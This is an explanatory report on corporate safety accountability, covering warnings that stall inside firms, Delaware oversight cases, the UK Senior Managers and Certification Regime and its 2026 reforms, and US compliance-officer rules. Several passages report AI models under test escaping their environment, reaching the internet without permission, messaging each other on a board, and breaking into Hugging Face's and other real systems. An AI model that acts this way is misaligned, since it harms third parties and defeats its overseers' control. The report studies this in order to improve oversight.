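# Accountable safety officers who report directly to boards and regulators

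## How a warning travels through a company, and where it can stop

An accountable safety officer is a named person who answers to the company's board, a government regulator or both for a defined part of the company's safety or compliance. Bank and nuclear plant regulators already require such roles, and the first laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) include parts of the idea. The roles exist because the employee who first sees a danger can rarely decide what to do about it. The warning has to go up, usually to a manager, then to the chief executive and the board, and at some point to a regulator outside the company. At each step, someone has to pass on bad news even though doing so may hurt them.

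### Boards, officers and regulators

Shareholders own a company and elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board sets priorities, monitors risk and can replace the chief executive. Officers, also called executives, run the company from day to day. They include the chief executive, the head of finance and the head of research. Some directors are also executives. A director counts as independent if they hold no job in the company and have no tie to its managers that would bias their judgement. An independent director can vote against the chief executive without risking their career.

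Outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives have the information and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

Large firms employ people to narrow that gap. A chief compliance officer checks that the firm follows the rules, and a chief risk officer measures and limits the risks it takes. Internal audit, a team outside management, tests whether the controls work and reports to the board. According to Schuett, the risk officer tells the board how much risk there is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that figure.

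A regulator is a public body with legal power over an industry. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for food makers, inspects their plants and requires each to keep a written safety plan. Inspectors see a plant only on the days they visit, so for the rest of the year the regulator depends heavily on what the company chooses or is required to report.

An employee's "reporting line" means both the people who pass their information up the company and the people who set their pay and can dismiss them. These are usually the same people, which causes much of the trouble with warnings.

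### Where the news stops

Many employees never tell their managers about a concern. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some time kept a concern to themselves. The reason they gave most often was fear of a bad label and the damage it would do to relationships they valued. Forty interviews are too few to show how common silence is across an economy. The reason still matters, because laws against retaliation (dismissal or other harm done to someone for raising a concern) can do little about a reputation for being difficult.

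Supervisors influence whether employees pass on warnings. Researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business found that employees who feel powerless are more likely to stay silent, but that this effect shrinks considerably when they think their supervisor is open to input. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of staff at a large healthcare organisation, similarly found that a good relationship with a supervisor made people less reluctant to bring that supervisor bad news. A statute cannot make a supervisor approachable, but it can give employees someone else to tell. This research also covers only part of a warning's route. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), which draws on 158 papers, is deliberately limited to informal upward communication and so leaves out whistleblowing to outsiders.

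When an employee does speak up, the manager who hears the warning has to judge it, and it may be about the manager's own work. According to *Sounds of Silence*, an article on why organisations go quiet, managers tend to avoid information that suggests weakness or error, and they find criticism less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates than from their own bosses. A manager may therefore discount a warning because it comes from a subordinate, even though that employee has the closest view of the problem.

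An extreme version came before the Delaware Court of Chancery in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders sued the company's global head of human resources, alleging that the department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation for complaining to it, and that the officer reported none of this to the directors. They also alleged that the officer had personally harassed employees. The court had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, and it let the case proceed. If they were true, the officer responsible for passing complaints up had the most to lose by doing so.

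The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) examines the step from chief executive to board. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold contaminated products in 2015. Three people died of listeria, a bacterial infection, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. The facts that follow come from a shareholder's complaint, which the court accepted as true when deciding whether the suit could proceed.

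Blue Bell's managers had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Two of the 2014 results arrived in the nine days before the board met on January 29, but they do not appear in the minutes of that meeting. The minutes for February, March and April have nothing on listeria either. The directors did hear good news that year. In April the vice president of operations told them about a favourable report from the state's environmental agency, and in September told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On February 13, 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The directors first discussed listeria on about February 25, two days after a recall had begun.

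The test results could fail to reach the board without any director suppressing them, because the board had no food safety committee, no regular meeting set aside for the subject and no rule that managers should bring it the results. Regulators' findings also entered the company below board level. When FDA inspectors found condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons in 2009, they reported it to the chief executive, who assured them that the company took condensation seriously.

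The same case shows how little independence a director can have. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, came from the family that had run Blue Bell since 1919, and in 2014 he also became chairman of the board. One director, W.J. Rankin, owed his career to Kruse's father, who had hired him as an assistant in 1981 and later made him head of finance. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after Rankin. The lower court still considered Rankin able to decide impartially whether the company should sue Kruse, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed.

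Warnings can also fail for reasons other than fear and self-interest. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another on a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed.

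OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. None of these accounts describes anybody hiding anything. One group had seen something odd, but nobody was responsible for connecting it with the group that had to make the decision.

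### What company law already asks

Delaware law, which governs a large share of big American companies, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Lawyers call this duty Caremark, after a 1996 case. Blue Bell's directors argued, and the lower court agreed, that the shareholder was really complaining about how well the company's monitoring worked. The Supreme Court answered that monitoring by managers was not enough and that the board had to make some effort to hear about it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) predicted that shareholders' lawyers would try to use the ruling after other safety disasters.

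The McDonald's ruling then applied the duty to officers. An officer who sees a red flag in their own area must deal with it or report it upward, and one with credible evidence of lawbreaking cannot dismiss it as another department's responsibility.

The law already obliges a company's directors and officers to pass on a warning, but the obligation is weak. An officer is liable only for bad faith, not carelessness. Bad faith means consciously ignoring a red flag or consciously failing to build a system that would reveal one. The lawsuits are also derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses, generally once the harm is done. The people who ate the ice cream, or a firm whose servers a model has entered, recover nothing from these lawsuits. The first manager to hear a warning is also usually not a director or officer, so the duty doesn't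 bind that manager.

### Five remedies

Legislators and regulators have added five stronger tools in particular industries, and each changes a different part of the route a warning takes. They tend to introduce several of these tools together, and people often discuss them as a single tool.

| Remedy | What the law does | What it can leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a responsible person | Puts one person's name against a defined area, so that a regulator can hold that person to account for it | Whom the person reports to, and who sets their pay |
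| Independence from management | Gives an officer a line to the board and limits management's control over the officer's pay and dismissal | Whether the officer can stop anything |
| Authority over operations | Lets an officer halt or refuse work without first winning an argument | Whether the board or the regulator ever hears of the problem |
| A personal duty to tell the regulator | Obliges a particular individual, as well as the company, to report certain facts | Whether that individual learns the facts |
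| An anonymous channel | Lets an employee report a concern inside the company without giving a name | What the recipient does about it |

A company can have any one of these without the others. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), the best-known law that names responsible people, makes named managers of financial firms personally answerable to regulators. This makes ignoring bad news riskier for them, but the regime mostly assigns responsibility within management. An executive who holds one of its roles normally has the same boss as before and takes bad news to the same people. The SM&CR therefore does little to get safety concerns past management, although admirers sometimes cite it as a model for doing so.

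The head of internal audit reports to the board and is independent of senior management, but the audit team takes no part in core operations. Auditors can tell the directors that a test is unsafe, but the directors or managers have to stop it. The auditors' independence also has to be maintained, since Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them.

Authority on its own has a different weakness. A plant manager may have the right to shut down a production line but also a bonus that depends on output. People with authority may also lack the facts. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided whether the evaluation should go on, and they might have decided differently had they known what another team had seen a month earlier.

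A safety officer with a personal duty to tell the regulator can act only on warnings that reach them, so a junior employee's silence can prevent a report just as an executive's can. An anonymous channel can help employees speak up, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to open one. But if the channel leads to a manager who wants to protect a launch, the warning can still stop there. Anonymity also offers less protection when only a few people could have seen the evidence.

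### A test case

An invented case makes it easier to see what each remedy would do.

An evaluator at a large AI company tests new models before release by giving them difficult security problems in a closed environment. The evaluator reads the logs of one test and finds that the model got onto the internet and entered another firm's computer system. That firm has no connection with the test and has not noticed the intrusion. The evaluator tells the team lead the same afternoon.

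The launch is three weeks away. The team lead accepts that the logs look bad but wants to wait until after launch, then investigate properly and tell whoever needs to know. The team lead has plausible reasons for waiting. The logs might be misleading, the model seems to have damaged nothing, and a false alarm would embarrass the whole team. Meanwhile the tests continue. The team lead answers to the head of research, whose bonus depends on the launch date, and the head of research answers to the chief executive. Neither of them knows about the problem, and the board next meets in a month, after the planned launch.

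Four things should happen soon, and they require different people. Someone with the authority should stop the tests, and someone should warn the other firm. The directors should learn of the break-in while they can still delay the launch, and so should the regulator, if the law gives it a say. The evaluator can do none of these alone without bypassing the person who writes their performance review.

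The technical half of the story resembles what happened in July 2026. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, too, have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The wait for the launch is invented. Schuett imagines a harsher version, in which an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power and the research lead, set on releasing it, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. In our story, the team lead has threatened nobody. The evaluator has heard a reasonable-sounding request to wait three weeks, and a law that punishes only retaliation would not yet apply.

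## Personal responsibility: the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers who examined British banks after the 2008 financial crisis, reported in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for failures on their watch by saying either that they had not known or that the decision was collective. Either answer could well be true, since a big bank takes many of its large decisions in committee and nobody at the top can follow every trading desk. But it left regulators with no individual to hold accountable. The commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) repeats this line. It was published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

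The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) tries to remove both excuses by setting out in writing, in advance, who is responsible for each part of a firm. The PRA runs it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Banks and credit unions joined the regime in March 2016, insurers in December 2018, and most other FCA-supervised firms a year later. The commission's complaint was that people can easily disown a responsibility once enough of them share it. It did not want to weaken boards or stop executives from delegating.

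### Jobs, duties and a map

The regime begins with a list of jobs that the regulators call senior management functions, and anyone who holds one is a senior manager. The list includes the chief executive, the head of finance and the head of operations, as well as some non-executives, such as the chair of the board and the chairs of its audit, risk and pay committees. The head of a business line can also count if the line holds at least £10 billion in assets or brings in more than a fifth of the firm's gross revenue.

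Except for short-term cover of up to 12 weeks, nobody has been able to take one of these jobs without a regulator's approval. The firm must first be satisfied that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty and reputation, competence, and personal finances. Then the PRA, the FCA or both review the application. In the year to September 2020, the PRA recorded 1,360 applications, 1,146 approvals and 98 withdrawals. It interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected an application.

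Approval may be less automatic than it looks, because a firm can withdraw an application before the decision and has every reason to if it expects to be refused. Some of the 98 withdrawals were probably rejections in effect. It is unclear how many, and much of the argument about the 2026 reforms depends on that number.

Some duties come with the job. The head of finance manages the firm's money and reports on it directly to the board, while the head of operations answers for internal systems and technology. The regulators also keep a list of "prescribed responsibilities" that every firm must divide among its senior managers. These cover the firm's culture, its use of outside suppliers and the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements, among other things. One senior manager must answer for the firm's compliance with the senior managers' rules. Small firms have a shorter list, and a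 credit union needs only one senior manager.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map, which brings together its management and governance arrangements. Readers can check the map for areas with no owner, or with two owners who each think the other is in charge. OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 was partly a gap of this kind, between two teams. But a map helps only if somebody has already thought of the danger that needs an owner.

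Certified staff rank below the senior managers and hold jobs in which they could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. Their firm must check every year that they are fit and proper. The regime leaves this check to firms because regulators under the previous system, the Approved Persons Regime, vetted so many people that they had too little attention left for those running the firms. Close to 14,800 people held the PRA's approval then. By 2020 the PRA counted about 7,850 senior management functions, and some people held more than one.

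A firm hiring a senior manager or a certified employee must also ask for references from that person's employers over the past six years. This is meant to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between banks.

Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone except support staff. They require integrity, due skill and care, and openness with the regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the law, delegate sensibly, and disclose what the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

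Pay rules that predate the SM&CR add a financial threat. Banks have to hold back part of the bonuses of people who take significant risks, and they can cancel the unpaid part or reclaim money already paid.

Under the regime, a trader's or an engineer's warning still follows the same route, but the boss who receives it now has a document on file that makes them responsible for the matter.

### What a regulator must prove

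The duty of responsibility is the legal core of the regime. It allows a regulator to act against a senior manager if three things are true:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to stop the breach from starting or continuing.

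The statements and maps exist largely to make the second element easy to prove. Before 2016, a regulator might have spent months working out who was in charge of something. Now the firm has already recorded who is responsible, and the manager will struggle to dispute that record later.

Most of the argument is therefore about the third element. The PRA considers the firm's size and complexity and, if the manager delegated the work, whether they arranged the delegation properly and monitored it. A manager whose area goes badly wrong can avoid liability if they did what a competent person would have done. Not knowing about a problem no longer fully protects a manager, because the regulator can ask whether a competent person would have found out.

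The regulator has to prove all three elements. The 2013 law that created the regime would instead have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, once a regulator had shown a breach in their area. The government dropped this reversal of the burden of proof in 2015, before it had applied to anyone. By then ministers planned to extend the regime from banks to the rest of regulated finance, including very small firms, for which they considered the reversal disproportionate. Lawyers had also objected that it was hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

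The difference matters most when records are too sparse to establish what a manager did in the months before a failure. The manager would have lost such a case under the original rule, but the regulator loses it under the present one.

In the invented case of the AI evaluator, suppose that an SM&CR-style law covered the company, that the head of research was the senior manager for model testing, and that the model's break-in put the company in breach of a rule. The first two elements of the test would then be easy to establish. The head of research would say that the team lead never mentioned the logs, a defence that might have been enough for a British banker before 2016. Under the third element, the regulator could still ask why the head of research had no standing instruction to escalate any unexplained network access the same day, and why nobody checked.

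A head of research who expects that question has a reason to give the instruction now, which is a real improvement on the starting position. But the evaluator still has no way to bypass the team lead, and the test applies only after the company has broken a rule.

### The TSB migration

The best-known application of the reasonable-steps standard followed a failed computer migration at TSB, a British retail bank. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived, but the platform did not work properly and many customers could not access their money. A sister company in TSB's banking group had built the platform and relied on many subcontractors to run it. The regulators fined the bank, and the PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer personally.

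The first two elements were easy to establish. The bank had failed to manage the risks of the project and of its supplier, and it settled with the regulators. The chief information officer was the senior manager for technology, a job that included the relationship with the supplier.

On reasonable steps, the PRA criticised how the officer had checked the supplier. Before the switch, TSB needed to know whether its sister company and the subcontractors were ready to run the platform. The sister company gave a written assurance, but part of it described what the subcontractors expected to have ready rather than what they had finished. The PRA thought a reasonable person in the post would have pressed them on this. It also thought the officer should have made sure that the bank kept reassessing the supplier's capacity throughout the project, instead of relying on an early judgement.

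The PRA found a breach of the senior managers' conduct rules and did not use the statutory duty of responsibility. The test under both is whether the manager took reasonable steps, so the same reasoning would apply to the duty.

This officer had accepted good news too easily but had not ignored any warning. A rule that punishes such easy acceptance gives executives a reason to look for bad news, which few other tools in company law do. Delaware's duty on directors and officers is breached only by bad faith, while the British standard is closer to ordinary carelessness.

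### Few penalties, many questions

Between January 2016 and the end of 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, six of them in the financial year 2019/20. At the end of that period, sixteen were still open and another was awaiting the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' decisions. Most of the cases the PRA had finished concerned breaches of the standards that applied before the SM&CR, because investigations take years. Penalties under the new rules have remained rare. Apart from the TSB officer, the prominent example is Jes Staley, the Barclays chief executive whom regulators fined for trying to identify a whistleblower.

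Regulators have imposed only a handful of penalties under a regime that covers thousands of senior managers, so fines alone are a weak threat. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly for supervision. In letters to firms after important meetings, it increasingly asks them to name the senior manager who will deal with each major risk. In a 2018 speech, Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, described the approach as asking "which senior manager is on the hook" and what will happen to that person if the work isn't done. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the SM&CR had helped them hold individuals to account.

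Most of the regime's effect probably comes from letting the regulator ask who is responsible for a problem. A regulator that writes to a bank about a weakness in its computer systems may wait a long time for an answer, but asking who is responsible for the weakness gives that person something to lose within the week. Asking takes almost no effort and requires no proof of a breach, though the regulator must already know about the weakness.

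Firms have been slower to use the regime's tools. If a firm responds to a breach of a conduct rule with a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut, it must tell the regulators. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff, numbers that it called modest. Either senior managers behaved very well or firms dealt with most problems in ways that they did not have to report.

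### Does it change behaviour?

The most cited evidence comes from the PRA's 2020 evaluation. The regulator surveyed a balanced sample of 140 of the firms it supervises, along with individual senior managers. Of the 117 senior managers who answered, 94% said the SM&CR had meaningfully improved behaviour at regulated institutions, as did 96% of 119 firms.

Those figures are remarkable for any piece of regulation, but the PRA itself warned that a survey of regulated firms by their own regulator needs careful reading. Respondents who might one day need the PRA's approval for a promotion have a reason to answer favourably. The 119 answers also came from firms' "governance functions", meaning the person or unit that supports the SM&CR inside each firm, and people who work on a regime every day are unlikely to report that it does nothing. The question was also about behaviour across the industry,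 which a respondent in one bank can see only in part.

Self-reports of this kind are still useful for learning about changes that managers see directly, such as whether their responsibilities became clearer or the handover from their predecessor improved. Firms in the PRA's survey described better handovers between senior staff, clearer board responsibilities and more useful training. About 97% said they had built the SM&CR into ordinary business to some degree, beyond what compliance required. Respondents are much less able to judge whether their bank is less likely to fail or to mistreat its customers.

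Surveying ordinary staff avoids part of the problem, because they are asked about their bosses rather than themselves. Each year the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks employees of its member firms whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This eight-point rise is encouraging, though much more modest than a 94% approval rate. However, the survey covered a widening population of employees over those years, so some of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The survey also began in the same year as the regime, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

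Data on pay come closest to a hard measure. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. But such cuts began before the SM&CR, and the PRA could not find any additional effect of the regime on them. Firms told the PRA that they considered a manager's formal responsibilities when setting bonuses, usually as one item on a longer scorecard.

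None of these sources measures whether the SM&CR led banks to take less risk or commit less misconduct. Its effect would be hard to isolate because regulators also raised capital requirements and tightened pay rules around the time it was introduced, and any of these changes could have made banks safer. Researchers could compare banks with firms that had not yet joined the regime, since insurers joined nearly three years after banks and most other firms nearly four. They may also be able to compare countries. By 2020 Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had adopted similar regimes and Ireland was preparing one, while the Dutch central bank instead monitored behaviour and culture inside banks directly.

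In June 2026 the Treasury minister Lord Stockwood told the House of Lords that the regime had vastly improved governance and conduct across the sector. He gave no figures for this in the speech, which Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) reproduces. He may be right, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, that senior managers know more clearly what they are accountable for and that their staff have noticed some difference.

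### Managers who protect themselves

An interview study reported on Oxford University's law blog found that the regime had encouraged defensive behaviour. Defensive managers put effort into being able to show that they acted properly, whether or not that effort makes the firm safer.

The reasonable-steps test makes it sensible for managers to record their decisions. A regulator will judge the manager years later, from documents, and a careful step that nobody wrote down is hard to tell from no step at all. The burden of proof lies with the regulator, but few people would want to rely on that with their career at stake. Some of this paperwork only shifts blame, but some is useful. A manager who has to write down why they accepted a supplier's assurance may notice that the reason is poor.

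Defensiveness could lead managers to pass on more warnings or fewer. Passing bad news up is about the easiest reasonable step a manager can take, so a frightened manager may send the board everything, including much that doesn't matter. That is better than what happened at Blue Bell, where the listeria results never appeared in the minutes, although a board can also miss a result in a long report. The same manager may prefer not to receive some news in writing. The law discourages this by holding managers responsible for what they ought to have known, but a regulator then has to reconstruct a conversation that left no record. The surveys do not settle which tendency is stronger.

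References create a similar problem lower down in firms. Some firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on their record, and employees had in turn become sensitive about such comments. The PRA replied that the regime was never meant to eliminate every error of judgement, since people learn from their errors, and it wondered whether firms were using references too punitively. An employee who thinks one recorded mistake could end their career has a strong reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

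Before 2016 many people also feared that able candidates would refuse senior roles. Most firms in the PRA's survey reported no such difficulty, although some found it hard to recruit from technology companies, partly because technology skills were in demand everywhere and partly because people at those companies were unfamiliar with the regime. Others worried that firms would avoid risk by replacing each senior manager with someone similar. The PRA had too little data to confirm or dismiss this. Nervousness within finance seems to have faded as people got used to the accountability rules, but in 2025 several firms told the Treasury that the rules still put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans.

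### Halving the burden

Ten years after the regime began, the government and both regulators set out to cut its regulatory burden by 50%. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published on 22 April, sets out the changes that need an Act of Parliament. The regulators have also made smaller changes under their existing powers.

| Part of the regime | Rule before the reforms | Plan |
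|---|---|---|
| Senior appointments | A regulator approves each senior manager in advance | For some roles, the firm vets the candidate and notifies the regulator |
| Staff below senior managers | By statute, the firm certifies them every year | The statutory scheme ends; firms must still check that staff are suitable |
| Statements of responsibilities | Statute lays down when firms must supply and update them | The regulators decide in their own rules |
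| Breaches of conduct rules | Firms report every formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut | For most staff below senior manager, firms report only final written warnings and dismissals |
| Duty of responsibility | Applies to all senior managers | No change, including for managers who take up their posts by notification |

The complaints behind the reforms are mostly about certification. Large firms told the Treasury that they carry out thousands of individual assessments a year, which occupy personnel staff, compliance staff and line managers, and that the certificate has become a formality. They also have to update statements of responsibilities for trivial changes, such as a temporary delegation. Firms that reported conduct breaches could not tell what the regulators did with the information.

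The other complaint is that approval takes too long. Baroness Bi, who chairs the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, told the House of Lords about people who had run their firms in European capitals, moved to London and then waited many months for permission to do the same job.

EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA estimates the second phase of changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of the regime's annual cost to them. The FCA puts the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion, after £61.7 million in one-off switching costs. Under the proposals, about 139,000 people would no longer need a certificate.

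Most of the 58 responses to the Treasury's consultation favoured reform. The published list of respondents consists mainly of financial firms, their trade associations and professional bodies, with the Financial Services Consumer Panel among the few exceptions, so broad support was to be expected. Opponents argued that without certification in statute, standards might diverge between firms and people below senior level might feel less personally accountable. They also argued that without advance approval, a firm might appoint someone unsuitable because its foreign headquarters insisted, and regulators would know less about who was joining and leaving senior posts.

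Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* make a similar point about notification. According to EconoTimes, the FCA accepts that lighter oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and it relies on firms' own duties and senior managers' accountability to limit the risk.

How much the change to approvals matters depends on why the 98 applications were withdrawn, which the PRA could find out from its files. If most of those firms had changed their plans, advance approval was stopping almost nobody, and the reform gives up only a formality. If regulators had privately persuaded the firms to drop unsuitable candidates, the reform removes the regime's best chance to keep such people out and leaves the regulator to remove them later, which is slower and harder.

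The case for dropping the certificates looks stronger. Nobody in the consultation seems to have produced evidence that the annual renewal catches people whom ordinary management would miss. The duty of responsibility, which is the main defence against the two old excuses, remains unchanged. Removing the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities is riskier than it might appear, because without clear and current statements a regulator would again have to argue about who was in charge. The Treasury expects the regulators to keep suitable requirements in their rulebooks.

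The government originally planned to change the law so that regulators could shorten the list of senior roles, but its lawyers concluded that regulators already had that power. Ministers also decided not to apply the SM&CR to stock exchanges and clearing houses for now, although a 2023 law allows it. Opponents of that extension had argued that staff there have little scope or incentive to take the risks that bank staff take. Scope and incentive for risk-taking are a reasonable basis for deciding where personal liability belongs, and anyone who wants to apply such a regime to a new industry will have to address them.

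Most of the first phase of changes took effect on 24 April 2026 under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), with improvements to reporting following on 10 July. These changes are administrative. For example, criminal record checks now stay valid for six months instead of three (FCA, 2026).

The larger changes are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the Lords on 19 May 2026. Lord Stockwood told peers that the bill was not about deregulation and that individuals would remain accountable for their decisions. Several peers had asked for that assurance before the debate. The Conservative spokesperson, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, welcomed the changes to the SM&CR but objected that the bill as a whole repeals law before Parliament has seen enough detail of what the regulators will replace it with. Baroness Bi said she was glad to see the conduct rules go. However, the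 Treasury plans to end only the statutory duties to report breaches and train staff, and to let the regulators keep the rules themselves.

UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Commons on 15 September and had reached committee stage by late November. On 22 October the PRA and FCA opened consultations on the rules that would follow. According to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), the plans would significantly reduce the number of roles that face enhanced checks. Responses are due by 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to settle the rules in the first half of that year and apply them in the second, if the bill passes.

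### Banks that use AI

British regulators treat a bank's use of AI as part of the work a senior manager already answers for, and have not created a separate senior role for it. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the manager in charge of lending remains responsible for the lending, and the head of operations remains responsible for the technology.

The PRA took the same approach to earlier technologies. It issued guidance on what senior managers should do about algorithmic trading and crypto assets, then advised its supervisors to rely on existing responsibilities wherever possible, so that expectations would not multiply with every new risk. A separate AI officer might also give other managers an excuse, since the head of lending could say that the model was someone else's job. The drawback of relying on existing roles is that several managers may share responsibility for a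 risk that affects several departments, so the responsibilities map has to show which of them decides.

The SM&CR applies to a bank that uses a model but not to the company that trained it, unless that company is also a regulated financial firm. A bank's head of operations who buys a model from an AI developer is therefore in much the same position as TSB's chief information officer. They rely on a supplier who knows far more about the system than they do, but they must still obtain good evidence that it will work, and they may have to explain years later why they believed what the supplier told them. Nobody at the AI developer has a matching duty under the SM&CR to make sure that this information was true.

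## Independence from management: compliance and risk officers in finance

The SM&CR gives managers a strong reason to deal with bad news, but it usually leaves the chief executive in control of their pay and jobs. Several American financial rules require a firm to name a chief compliance officer, and the stricter ones limit executives' power to hire, pay and fire that officer.

Firms use the word "independent" freely, so it needs a test. Four questions cover most of it:

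1. Who appoints the officer?
2. Who sets the officer's pay?
3. Who can dismiss the officer?
4. Who hears the officer without management in the room?

If the chief executive appoints the officer, sets their pay, can dismiss them and attends all their meetings with the directors, the officer is no more independent than any other manager, whatever their title. Protection from dismissal by the chief executive and private meetings with the directors each do little good without the other.

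### Three American rules

The strictest rule, Rule 38a-1, covers investment funds, such as mutual funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2003. A fund usually has no staff of its own, so a separate company, the investment adviser, picks the investments and runs the office, while the fund's board looks after the investors' interests. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the appointment, pay and removal of the fund's compliance officer (SEC, 2016). At least once a year, the officer gives the board a written report and meets the independent directors separately.

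The report must cover broken laws and any significant weakness in the design of the fund's or the adviser's procedures, so the officer should report a weakness before it causes a violation. Blue Bell's managers had no comparable rule about listeria tests. Rule 38a-1 also forbids anyone at the fund or its adviser from coercing, manipulating or misleading the officer.

The protection is incomplete, though. The board decides whether the officer keeps their responsibilities at the fund, but the adviser often employs the officer and so still controls the rest of their career.

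The SEC release that adopted Rule 38a-1 also created Rule 206(4)-7, a much shorter rule for investment advisers. The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, requires an adviser to adopt written procedures, review them every year and designate one of its own supervised staff to administer them. It does not specify who approves the officer's pay or dismissal, or require the officer to report to a board. The owner of a small firm can serve as the compliance officer.

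One reason for this is that many advisers are small partnerships with no independent directors for their officers to report to. But the same three-paragraph rule applies to the largest asset managers in the country, which could easily do more.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its Rule 3.3 requires "the board of directors or the senior officer" of a swap dealer or futures broker to appoint the compliance officer and approve the officer's pay (CFTC, 2013). Only the board or senior officer can remove the compliance officer, and one of them must meet the officer at least once a year and whenever the officer asks.

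The compliance officer may report to either the board or the senior officer. CFTC's *Chief Compliance Officer Duties and Annual Report Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants* (2018) defines the senior officer as the chief executive or an equivalent, so a firm can follow the rule while its chief executive hires, pays and fires the compliance officer. Two trade associations asked the CFTC to also let the officer report to a more senior compliance, risk or legal officer elsewhere in the corporate group. The CFTC refused because it meant the direct line to protect the officer from influence, interference and retaliation. When the officer reports to the chief executive, that line protects the officer from the head of trading but not from the chief executive.

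| Question | Rule 38a-1 (investment funds) | Rule 206(4)-7 (investment advisers) | Rule 3.3 (swap dealers and futures brokers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the officer? | The board approves the choice, with a majority of independent directors | The adviser | The board or the chief executive |
| Who sets the pay? | The board approves it, with the same majority | The adviser | The board or the chief executive approves it |
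| Who can dismiss the officer? | Only the board, with the same majority | The adviser | Only the board or the chief executive |
| Who hears the officer without management? | The independent directors, at least once a year | Nobody, as far as the rule goes | Possibly nobody, since the required meeting can be with the chief executive |
| What does the officer send the regulator? | No regular report | No regular report | An annual report, within 90 days of the end of the financial year |

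The best part of Rule 3.3 is the annual report, in which the compliance officer must describe every material breach, what the firm did about it, and the money and staff available for compliance, including any serious shortage. A chief executive can weaken a compliance officer without firing them by cutting the compliance budget. Under CFTC guidance, the report should explain why resources are still adequate after such a cut. The guidance also says that a report with no recommendations for improvement may itself raise concerns.

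However, the compliance officer must give the report to the board or the chief executive for review before it goes to the CFTC, and nothing in Rule 3.3 forbids them to ask for changes. Under a different CFTC rule, which covers swap data repositories (the companies that keep records of swap trades), the directors and the senior officer may not require the compliance officer to change the report, according to FindLaw. The only safeguard a swap dealer's compliance officer can cite is the report's certification, in which either the officer or the chief executive declares, under penalty of law, that the report is accurate and complete in all material respects.

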